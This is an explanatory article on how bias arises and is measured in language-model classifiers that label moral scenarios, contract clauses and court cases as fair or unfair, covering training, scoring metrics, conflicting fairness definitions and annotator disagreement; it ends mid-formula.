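# Bias in language-model classifiers that judge fairness in moral and legal text

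## How a language model is trained to judge fairness

A language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large body of text. With further work, it can also act as a classifier, which assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. Researchers have built classifiers whose labels are verdicts, such as "fair" or "unfair", "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and "claimant wins" or "claimant loses". These models learn from texts that people have already judged, not from a written theory of fairness, so they can also pick up those people's leanings, the slant of the question they answered, or the habits of the courts whose rulings served as answers. Such bias is hard to detect because researchers usually test a classifier by checking whether it agrees with more judgements of the same kind.

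This research uses four kinds of text, including everyday moral scenarios and forum disputes. The everyday scenarios are mostly a sentence or two long. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected more than 130,000 examples for the ETHICS dataset, and *JETHICS* (2025) applies the same categories in Japanese. Forum disputes are longer. On one Reddit board, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users vote. Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022), in *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, gathered about 175,000 of these posts and trained models that matched the board's verdict up to 87% of the time. The researchers caution against treating that figure as evidence of general moral ability.

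Contract clauses come mainly from the terms of service people accept when they open an online account. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) gives "Please check the latest rates before you make your call" as an example of a fair clause. Its unfair example lets the company change those rates at any time without notice. For court cases, the model reads the facts and claims and predicts the outcome. *Benchmarking Case Outcome Prediction for the UK Employment Tribunal* (Sargeant and Steffek) describes about 19,000 cases with four possible outcomes. Models are trained on different questions, such as whether a claim is reasonable, whether a person behaved badly, whether a term is unfair to consumers and whether a claimant wins. Training on one of these gives no particular reason to trust a model's answers to the others.

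### From a sentence to a reference label

For the justice part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to write claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z." The workers first had to pass a qualification test. Each wrote two reasonable claims and two unreasonable ones, with wording as similar as possible across the four. A claim was reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make it in typical circumstances. For example, "I deserve a raise because I work hard" might be paired with "I deserve a raise because I own a red car." Both sentences contain "deserve" and "raise", so a model cannot tell them apart by those words and has to use the reason.

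Annotators then assign labels to the texts in the dataset. In ETHICS, five other workers relabelled each claim, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four of them agreed. Suppose four workers mark the raise sentence reasonable and the fifth does not, on the ground that a salary already pays for hard work. The sentence stays in the dataset with the label "reasonable". Hendrycks and colleagues would have discarded it after a three-to-two split, whereas a simple majority vote would have kept it with the same label. Researchers treat the final label, called the reference label, as the right answer, and it does not record the fifth worker's objection.

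Other datasets take their reference labels from existing judgments. Alhassan and colleagues hired no annotators, because each Reddit post already carried the verdict of its top-voted comment. They then merged some of the forum's categories, so that "everyone here is in the wrong" counted the same as "you are in the wrong". The labels for the tribunal cases come from the judge's ruling, which GPT-4-turbo, a general language model, classified as one of the four outcomes.

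Finally, the researchers divide the collection into training and test sets. The justice part of ETHICS has 21,791 claims for training and 2,704 for an ordinary test. Hendrycks and colleagues chose another 2,052 for a "hard" test because two small trial models got them most badly wrong. The model trains only on the first set, so it has never been given the answers to the test claims.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

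BERT, a small language model that researchers have used for this work for years, first goes through pre-training, in which it reads a lot of ordinary text with some words hidden and learns to fill them in. Guessing the missing word in "she got the promotion because she worked ___" requires some record of how people write about work and reward. The model therefore contains associations between effort and what people deserve before anyone shows it a moral judgement.

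Fine-tuning is further training of that model on labelled examples of one task. Say the raise sentence has landed in the training portion. Software cuts it into word pieces, the model turns these into a long list of numbers, and a small added layer turns the list into two probabilities, one for each label. At first the model might give "reasonable" a probability of 0.60. The training procedure computes a penalty, or loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the reference label:

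$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{reference label})$$

Here the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss. If the probability later reaches 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. Hendrycks and colleagues ran through the training claims two or four times, in batches of 8 or 16. The loss depends only on the model's probability and the recorded label, so a claim on which all five annotators agreed counts as much as one on which four did, and a mistaken label counts as much as a correct one.

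A prompted model gets no such training on the task. It is a general language model, of the kind behind chatbots, and the researcher asks it for a label. Hendrycks and colleagues showed GPT-3 32 labelled claims and then asked about a new one, "Would most people believe this reasonable or unreasonable to say?" Juttu and colleagues gave no examples. Their instruction cast the model as a legal expert, listed the sorts of term that count as unfair, and asked for a 0 or a 1 for each clause. In a set-up like theirs, the reference labels are used only for scoring. Any bias in the model must come from its general training or the wording of the request, and there is no task-specific training set to inspect for the cause.

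In 2020, prompting did much worse than fine-tuning on the ordinary test. Prompted GPT-3 scored 15.2% on the justice claims and the best fine-tuned model scored 59.9%, by a strict count explained below. Much of the field has since moved to prompting. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) ranked ten models on tests in English and several South Slavic languages. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, both prompted without examples, had average ranks of 2.29 and 2.36, ahead of the fine-tuned BERT-type models at 3.21. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) reports that most current classification by large models relies on two techniques: putting a few examples in the prompt, and asking the model to reason in steps before it answers.

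Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still beat most prompted models at sorting texts by topic and genre, and these models remain faster and cheaper for large volumes. Some systems use both. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned model labels survey answers and passes only those with a confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5, now an old model. This cost 4.4% as much to run as sending every answer to GPT-3.5. None of these three comparisons involved moral or legal verdicts, so they show trends in text classification generally, but not which method judges fairness better.

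### What the score counts

If the raise sentence had been in the test set instead, the model would have labelled it once, without feedback, and the researchers would have compared its answer with the reference label. Repeating this for the whole test set produces a table of correct and incorrect answers. The table below covers the contract clauses that Juttu and colleagues gave to o3-mini, a prompted model from OpenAI. The counts are those that reproduce their published percentages.

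| | Model answers "unfair" | Model answers "fair" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label "unfair" | 94 | 9 | 103 |
| Reference label "fair" | 126 | 713 | 839 |
| Total | 220 | 722 | 942 |

Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test items on which the model matches the reference label. The model correctly labeled 94 unfair clauses and 713 fair ones out of 942 in total, an accuracy of 85.7%. Accuracy can be misleading when one label is rare, as "unfair" is here. A program that answered "fair" every time would score 89.1% (839 out of 942) without catching a single unfair clause.

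Two other measures, precision and recall, focus on the "unfair" label. Precision is the share of the model's "unfair" answers that match the reference labels, 94 of 220, or 42.7%. Recall is the share of clauses with an "unfair" reference label that the model identifies, 94 of 103, or 91.3%. So o3-mini misses few unfair clauses but wrongly flags many fair ones. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. For the "unfair" label it is 58.2%.

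The same calculation for the "fair" label gives 91.4%. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, 74.8%, so the 103 unfair clauses count as much as the 839 fair ones. The program that always answers "fair" has higher accuracy than o3-mini but a far lower macro-F1, 47.1%.

The make-up of the test set matters just as much when comparing two models. Juttu and colleagues report an F1 of 89.2% for a fine-tuned BERT, compared with 58.2% for o3-mini. But they drew BERT's clauses from a sample with equal numbers of fair and unfair ones, while only about 11% of o3-mini's were unfair. If BERT made errors at the same rates on clauses in that natural proportion, about half of the clauses it flagged as unfair would actually be fair, and its F1 would fall to roughly 63%. Its lead over o3-mini would shrink from 31 points to about five.

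Their own trial on web pages fits this estimate. BERT flagged 188 of 937 entries from a large collection of scraped terms of service, or 20%, almost exactly the share those error rates would produce if 11% of the entries were unfair. The entries had no reference labels, so it is unknown how many of the 188 were correctly flagged.

The scoring rule can affect a score more than the choice of model. On the justice claims, Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit only when a model got all four related claims right, which random guessing would do one time in sixteen. A small BERT scored 26.0% on the ordinary test under this rule. *just-bert-base*, a model of the same design fine-tuned on the justice data and published online, scores 74.6% when each sentence counts separately, and 58.4% on the hard test. The 2020 figures from Hendrycks and colleagues may also be slightly high, because they used the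 ordinary test set to choose their training settings and then reported the best run.

### Who uses these classifiers

The clearest working example is in Poland, where the consumer protection authority, UOKiK, has used an AI tool to search standard contracts for unlawful terms since early 2023, according to Chambers' *Consumer law AI is reviewing your contract templates online right now*. Chambers adds that the tool learned partly from the official register of abusive clauses. OPI PIB, a Polish research institute, developed the tool, which is called ARBUZ. It combines search methods with transformer models, the family that includes BERT and the GPT models, and UOKiK's staff decide whether to act on what it finds. In *Deploying AI-based tools*, Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran (2025), lawyers at UOKiK, listed the need for continuous human-led training and supervision among the main difficulties.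 UOKiK (2026) also describes pilot tests in which staff tried a general model, GPT-4, on manipulative web design, such as fake countdown timers.

In the United States, AAA-ICDR (2025), a large provider of private dispute resolution, opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. Its developers trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. It drafts a reasoned award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. This goes beyond classification, but the system learns from earlier decisions much as a classifier does. It had not yet produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the provider nonetheless expects to extend it to consumer and employment disputes.

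Other uses are still proposals. Juttu and colleagues suggest that regulators and watchdog groups could use classifiers to check far more contracts than lawyers can read. Sargeant and Steffek hope that outcome prediction will widen access to justice by helping people in a dispute make better-informed decisions. The makers of *just-bert-base*, by contrast, warn against any use of their model in real moral decisions.

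People who rely on such a tool usually know only how often it agreed with the reference labels. A model that nearly always agrees with them can still be flawed, because the labels themselves may be wrong and the remaining errors may be concentrated in certain kinds of cases. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, fine-tuned two BERT-type models to detect moral themes in social media posts and found that the overall scores concealed large differences between themes. The scores also depended on where the posts came from. Overall F1 fell by 14.9% when models trained on Twitter labelled Reddit posts, but by only 1.5% when models trained on Reddit labelled Twitter posts.

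## What counts as bias in a classifier that judges fairness

When researchers call a classifier biased, they may mean any of five things. It may be less accurate for one group of people than for another, or make different kinds of mistakes about each group. It may give one group a certain verdict more often. Its verdict may change when only a person's identity changes in the text. Or its verdicts may match the judgements of some groups better than those of others. Each kind of bias is measured with its own formula, and a classifier can do well on one measure and badly on another.

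### The five measures

Suppose a classifier reads 100 complaints about treatment at work from each of two groups, A and B, and labels the treatment in each complaint "fair" or "unfair". The reference label is "unfair" for 60 of group A's complaints and 40 of group B's. In the formulas below, $y$ is the reference label, $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's label and $g$ is the complainant's group. "Unfair" is the positive class, so a false positive is a complaint that the classifier labels "unfair" when the reference label is "fair".

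Performance parity means that the classifier scores equally well for every group. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, a collection of four court datasets, calculate macro-F1 separately for each group and report the spread as a standard deviation:

$$\text{disparity} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(F_g - \bar{F}\right)^2}$$

Here $F_g$ is the macro-F1 for group $g$, and $\bar{F}$ is the average over all $G$ groups. If the classifier scores 80% for group A and 70% for group B, the disparity is 5 points.

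Equalized odds means equal error rates. The false positive rate must be the same in both groups, and so must the false negative rate, the share of "unfair" cases that the classifier misses:

$$P(\hat{y}=\text{unfair} \mid y=\text{fair}, g=A) = P(\hat{y}=\text{unfair} \mid y=\text{fair}, g=B)$$

$$P(\hat{y}=\text{fair} \mid y=\text{unfair}, g=A) = P(\hat{y}=\text{fair} \mid y=\text{unfair}, g=B)$$

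If a classifier wrongly upholds 8 of group A's 40 complaints with the reference label "fair", its false positive rate for that group is 20%. Equalized odds requires the same rate for group B, so the classifier would have to wrongly uphold 12 of that group's 60 complaints with that label. Equalized odds also requires the two groups to have equal true positive rates. Researchers often report only the larger of the gaps in these two rates, as the "equalized odds difference".

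Demographic parity compares verdict rates and leaves the reference label out:

$$P(\hat{y}=\text{unfair} \mid g=A) = P(\hat{y}=\text{unfair} \mid g=B)$$

A classifier that matched every reference label would uphold 60% of group A's complaints and 40% of group B's, so it would miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

Counterfactual fairness concerns a single case. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give the standard definition, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017:

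$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = o \mid Z=z, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = o \mid Z=z, A=a)$$

In this formula, $A$ is the person's identity, whose actual value is $a$, and $z$ is everything else known about the case. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the verdict the model would have given had the identity been $a'$. The probability of any outcome $o$ should be the same whether the identity is $a$ or $a'$. Suppose a parent complains that their boss refused to let them leave early on the day of a school play. A classifier fails this test if it answers "unfair" for a mother and "fair" for a father.

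With text, researchers usually approximate this by swapping the words that reveal identity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists one such test of moral judgement, GenMO, which pairs short stories about a man with matching stories about a woman. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) estimates how personal details change the prison sentence a prompted model predicts. For Qwen2.5 72B, describing the defence lawyer as non-binary instead of male shortened the predicted sentence by about 1.8 months.

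A word swap only roughly approximates the full definition. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, point out that a realistic counterfactual would differ in more than the features visible in the text. A woman who had lived as a man might have had a different job, a different dispute and a different way of describing it. Deleting identity from the text does not solve the problem either. In their example, Alice, who grew up in Portugal, has an easy time on a trip to South America, and deleting "Portugal" removes the reason the trip was easy.

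In the measures so far, the groups are people whose cases the classifier judges. Agreement by group concerns the people who do the judging:

$$\text{agreement}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = m_i^{k}\right]$$

Here $m_i^k$ is the majority verdict of annotators from group $k$ on text $i$, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A gap between groups shows the model's positionality, the social standpoint that its verdicts match best. Suppose younger and older annotators disagree about 30 of 100 complaints, and the reference labels match the older annotators' verdicts each time. A perfectly accurate classifier agrees with the older annotators on all 100 complaints and with the younger ones on 70. It could agree equally with both groups by matching each on 15 of the disputed complaints, but the formula doesn't determine which 15. Equal agreement is therefore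 a doubtful goal, though the gap is still worth knowing.

### Why the measures conflict

The next table shows the results of applying four imaginary classifiers to the 200 complaints, including the precision of their "unfair" verdicts. Equal precision across groups is called predictive parity. Each cell lists the figure for group A first.

| Classifier | Verdict rate ("unfair") | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | Accuracy |
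|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches every reference label | 60% / 40% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Equal verdict rates | 50% / 50% | 0% / 17% | 17% / 0% | 100% / 80% | 90% / 90% |
| Equal error rates | 56% / 44% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 86% / 73% | 80% / 80% |
| Equal precision | 60% / 40% | 30% / 13% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 76% / 84% |

To equalise verdict rates, the classifier has to reject ten of group A's valid complaints and uphold ten of group B's unfounded ones. Accuracy is then 90% for both groups, so a researcher who checked only accuracy and verdict rates would find no difference, even though all the wrongly rejected complaints come from group A. If error rates are equal instead, an "unfair" verdict is less reliable for group B. If precision is equal instead, the classifier upholds unfounded complaints from group A more than twice as often as those from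 group B.

Some of these conflicts are mathematically unavoidable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied models that assign each person a probability of having some property, and set three conditions for fairness. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of people with a score of 70% have the property. The average score of people who have the property must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who lack it. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of people with the property. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires coming close to one of those cases. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for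 yes-or-no verdicts, using an equation that links the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), precision and the base rate $p$: $\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$. If base rates differ and precision is equal but imperfect, the two groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

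In the last row of the table, both groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that this is possible with unequal base rates if the false positive rates differ. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 30%, for group A and 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 13%, for group B.

The proofs take the base rates as given, which is a large assumption for a classifier that judges fairness. A reference label of "unfair" is somebody's judgement, whereas whether a patient has a disease does not depend on who is asked. Group A may really have been treated worse, or annotators may have believed group A more readily when the facts were the same, in which case the gap between 60 and 40 is label bias. A classifier that copied those labels would show no errors in either group, but its verdict rates would still differ, which is a good reason to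 report the gap. However, we cannot tell from the gap which explanation is correct, and Anthis and colleagues observe that people rarely, if ever, regard demographic parity alone as enough for fairness.

### When identity should change the verdict

Counterfactual fairness is an imperfect standard for legal cases because a verdict sometimes should depend on who someone is. If a company dismisses a clerk because she is pregnant, changing the pregnancy to a planned holiday changes the legal question. Refusing to install a ramp may breach a duty to an employee who uses a wheelchair, but not to a colleague who can climb the stairs. A bar may lawfully reject a 15-year-old job applicant because of their age, but it has no such excuse for rejecting a 50-year-old. A classifier that gave the same verdict on both versions of these cases would pass a simple swap test but get the law wrong.

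In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test of whether language models can tell when to treat groups differently. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Their test has eight parts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half the questions and the same in the other half. One part covers US law. An author with legal training collected 66 situations from case law in which the law permits or requires different treatment, and the team reworded each about 15 times. In one question, a shop bans all headwear, and the model must say which item the shop may refuse to let an interviewee wear. The answer is the baseball cap, not the hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

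Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{c}{c+w}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions that call for different treatment, $c$ is the number of those the model gets right, and $w$ is the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly singles out a group. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 different-treatment questions right and wrongly singles out a group on 300 equal-treatment questions scores 0.70 on both measures, compared with one third for guessing.

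In tests of ten prompted models in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on two popular older benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Models with more general ability did better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware. The common remedy of telling a model to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in almost every trial on three of the larger models. In one pattern, a model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then denied it when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged the model to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so neither approach taught the models when identity matters.

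Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, dispute the idea that models can't recognize when a situation calls for different treatment. They argue that a model asked to do two hard things at once falls back on an easier rule, equal treatment. Their prompt separates the steps by having the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question. They tested it on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and other models from 2026. Its DiffAware score was higher than those of all four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

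The improvement is real, but less of it may come from good judgement than the total suggests. Half the questions call for different treatment, but in the first step Llama-3 8B chose "different" at least 98.9% of the time on every test. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97% of questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always answers "different" can score well on DiffAware without telling the cases apart. On two of the four tests, replacing the model's first answer with either the correct or the wrong one made little difference to its final decisions. Zhang and colleagues also tested this method only on the half of the benchmark that concerns values, not on the legal questions.

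Any test of this kind needs an answer key, and some of the answers are disputed. The hijab question has a basis in statute, but the benchmark also includes the politically disputed question of whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging the eight parts. Demir and colleagues met the same difficulty when they sorted about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether a change of race or gender should not alter the response, must alter it, or may do either. They describe the sorting as a set of contestable moral claims. A changed verdict is evidence of bias only where identity should have made no difference, so a counterfactual test depends on judging that correctly first.

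### Direct and indirect discrimination

Chalkidis and colleagues explain that European Union law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with such a characteristic at a disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. US law similarly distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which is a disproportionate harm that the defendant must justify. Many human rights treaties also allow "positive action" in favour of groups that have suffered discrimination.

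A counterfactual test corresponds most closely to the legal concept of direct discrimination, but the legal definition depends on a "comparable situation", and swapping a pronoun cannot establish that two situations are comparable. The test can also miss indirect discrimination completely. If a classifier rejects complaints written in ungrammatical English, for example, changing "Polish" to "British" in the text would not change the verdict, because the classifier responds to the grammar. Comparing verdict rates or error rates for native and non-native speakers could reveal the disadvantage.

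Such a gap is only the start of a claim of indirect discrimination, because none of the formulas tests whether the gap is justified. One common check, the four-fifths rule, divides the lower of the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes by the higher. A result below 0.8 counts as a warning. The classifier that matches every reference label in the table upholds 40% of group B's complaints and 60% of group A's. The ratio is 0.67, so the classifier fails the check even if all its verdicts are right.

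### Which measure suits law

Chalkidis and colleagues argue for performance parity in tools that assist lawyers, judges and people without a lawyer. If a tool works worse on one group's cases, that group gets worse help. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it minimises the average loss over all cases, and a small group contributes little to that average. They reject the main alternative, "equal odds", because they say it often conflicts with the rule of law. But their examples of it are a court that rules the same way for men and women on similar facts, which is counterfactual fairness, and a court that gives both sexes equal shares of favourable decisions, which is demographic parity. Equalized odds, as defined above, does not require equal shares of favourable decisions, so the objection barely applies to it.

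Performance parity can fail even when a classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, because F1 scores fall when one label is rare, as in the estimate for BERT on contract clauses. A classifier that misses 20% of unfair cases and wrongly flags 20% of fair ones has a macro-F1 of 80% in a group where half the cases are unfair, but 66% in a group where one in ten is. Chalkidis and colleagues found a difference of 21.5 points between cases against two groups of European states, and explaining a difference like this requires a breakdown by type of error.

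The case for equal error rates is best known from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is not a language model and relies on questionnaires and criminal records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both were right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ that much, ratings that are equally likely to be correct for both groups must have different error rates.

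Chouldechova also worked out what the difference could cost people. Suppose a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty $t_{\max}$ and a low-risk rating the minimum $t_{\min}$. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants is then

$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min})(\text{FPR}_{\text{black}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{white}})$$

If defendants labeled high risk serve two years and those labeled low risk serve one, a 20-point gap in the false positive rate means that black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 0.2 years longer.

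*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against using error rates to measure how well a group fares. It shows that a group's false positive rate depends on the mix of cases in the group, and that making predictions worse can sometimes lower it. In the earlier example, the classifier with equal error rates wrongly upholds 8 of group A's 40 unfounded complaints. If 40 more people from group A send in obviously baseless complaints and the classifier rejects them all, the false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, even though nobody in the original group gets a different verdict.

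This is a good argument against forcing error rates to be equal across groups, but a weaker one against reporting them. When a verdict decides whether a complaint goes forward, rejecting a valid complaint and upholding a baseless one harm different people. Accuracy and macro-F1 combine these two mistakes in one number, so separate error rates are more useful for most legal purposes if the reference labels are sound and the groups' cases are reasonably alike.

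### What different kinds of evidence measure

Studies of bias in these classifiers use several designs, and each supports a different claim.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by group of parties, region or area of law | Performance parity | The reference labels are right |
| False positive and false negative rates by group | Equalized odds | The reference labels are right |
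| Share of each group's texts with a given verdict | Demographic parity | The groups' cases are alike, if a gap is to count as bias |
| Pairs of texts that differ only in a pronoun, name or stated identity | Counterfactual fairness | Identity should not matter in these cases |
| Comparison with annotators from different groups | Agreement by group | The annotators represent their groups |

Experiments that swap pronouns or gender often report the difference in verdict rates. Because the texts are otherwise identical, a difference cannot come from the cases themselves, so it is stronger evidence of bias than the same gap in real complaints. But if a swap turns ten verdicts from "fair" to "unfair" and ten others from "unfair" to "fair", the verdict rates stay equal even though 20 verdicts depended on gender.

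A study may also measure something other than its stated idea of fairness. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, fine-tuned a BERT-type model on European Court of Human Rights cases. They start from the counterfactual principle that legally equivalent cases should get the same prediction whoever the parties are. But they measure gaps in verdict rates and error rates between groups of real applicants, whose cases may not be equivalent. They compare cases under the same article of the human rights convention, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

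Bias metrics can compare groups of texts as well as groups of people. Naranbat and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models' results on posts from Twitter and posts from Reddit. For the moral theme of authority, they reported a demographic parity difference of 0.22 to 0.23 and an equalized odds difference of 0.40 to 0.41. These figures show that the models behaved differently on the two platforms, but they don't measure how the models treat women, older people or any other group of users.

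## How annotators' perspectives become the labels

Performance parity and equalized odds both assume that the reference labels are right. The main argument for doubting this starts with the people who supply the labels:

1. People disagree about what is fair.
2. Their disagreements partly follow the groups they belong to and their general outlook.
3. The people who label datasets are not a representative sample of the public.
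4. When annotators disagree, a majority vote keeps the most common answer and throws the others away.

If annotators disagree along demographic lines and voting hides that disagreement, the reference labels record the view of whichever group supplies most of the annotators, and a model fine-tuned on those labels learns that view as the right answer. There is good evidence that people disagree and that voting hides it, but how closely the disagreement follows demographic groups is much more contested.

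### How a divided pool produces a uniform label

Suppose a firm promotes its longest-serving clerk over a colleague who does better work. In a pool of annotators, 70% think promotion should depend on performance and call this unfair. The other 30% think loyalty should count and call it fair. If the whole pool votes on 100 cases that divide it this way, and the majority decides each label, all 100 are labeled "unfair". Someone who downloads the dataset can't tell from these labels that 30% of the annotators disagreed with every one.

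Most datasets use only a few annotators for each text, so chance plays a part. With five annotators drawn at random, the probability that at least three call a case unfair is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{5-k} \approx 0.84$$

About 84 of the 100 cases would therefore get the majority's label, and with 11 annotators about 92 would. Hiring more annotators is the usual way to make labels more reliable, but here it removes more of the minority view. A stricter rule, such as the four-out-of-five agreement required for ETHICS, doesn't help either. In this example, it would keep about 53 cases as "unfair" and 3 as "fair" and discard the other 44, so the remaining labels would look even more unanimous than those from a simple vote.

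Expert annotators disagree too. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether passages from court decisions applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 items, compared with about half expected by chance. Another annotator settled the remaining 339, so one person decided a third of the reference labels.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) found that majority votes poorly represent many individual annotators, but found much weaker evidence that they misrepresent particular groups. The study covered eight labelling tasks involving hate speech, sentiment and emotion, and scored each annotator's agreement with the majority on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In the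 sentiment data, which included annotators' backgrounds, white annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. That gap is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the typical spread within either group. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

### Who labels moral datasets

*Social Chemistry 101* is a large collection of everyday moral rules that researchers often use to train and test models. According to its 2020 paper, 137 workers helped label it. Of these, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), which covers the moral assumptions in chatbot replies, also used workers in the United States, 25% of whom leaned conservative.

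Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that most of the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry have a label from just one annotator. Each of those labels is one person's opinion, with no majority vote to override it.

Recruiting a more varied pool of annotators only partly solves the problem. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that when few people label each text, they are unlikely to include someone with relevant experience. For example, if 10% of the pool are wheelchair users, a panel of three judging a complaint about access to a building has a 27% chance of including at least one, and a less than 3% chance of having a majority who are.

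### NLPositionality

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, tested whose views such datasets match. They asked people around the world to relabel texts from existing datasets, then compared each group's answers with the original labels. The participants were unpaid volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn how they compare with others. In total, 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 annotations on 600 texts. Half of the texts came from a hate speech dataset and half from Social Chemistry. For the 300 Social Chemistry texts, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings of how acceptable the actions described were.

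Some answers differed by group, as the argument predicts. Women rated "telling a woman what to do" −1.33 on average, which counted as "it's bad", while men rated it −0.38, which counted as "it's okay".

For each group, Santy and colleagues averaged the ratings of each text and correlated these averages with the dataset's original labels. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for African-Islamic countries and 0.45 for Latin American ones. It was 0.74 for college-educated people and 0.56 for those who had not reached high school. GPT-4, prompted without examples, showed a similar regional pattern, with correlations of 0.74, 0.47 and 0.47 for the same three regions. Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset best matches Western, white,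 college-educated and younger people, who resemble its original annotators.

Random variation, or noise, may explain some of these gaps. The English-speaking group gave 8,289 ratings, or about 28 per text, while the Latin American group gave 281, fewer than one per text. An average of 28 ratings is fairly stable, but a single rating includes one person's quirks and mistakes. This noise lowers the correlation between two groups even if their underlying views are identical, and it matters more when a group's members agree less with each other. Santy and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.51 for the English-speaking group, 0.33 for the Latin American group and 0.20 for the African-Islamic group.

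A standard formula from psychological testing gives a rough estimate of the effect. It treats $\alpha$ as the reliability of one person's rating, with $n$ ratings per text:

$$r_{\text{expected}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}}$$

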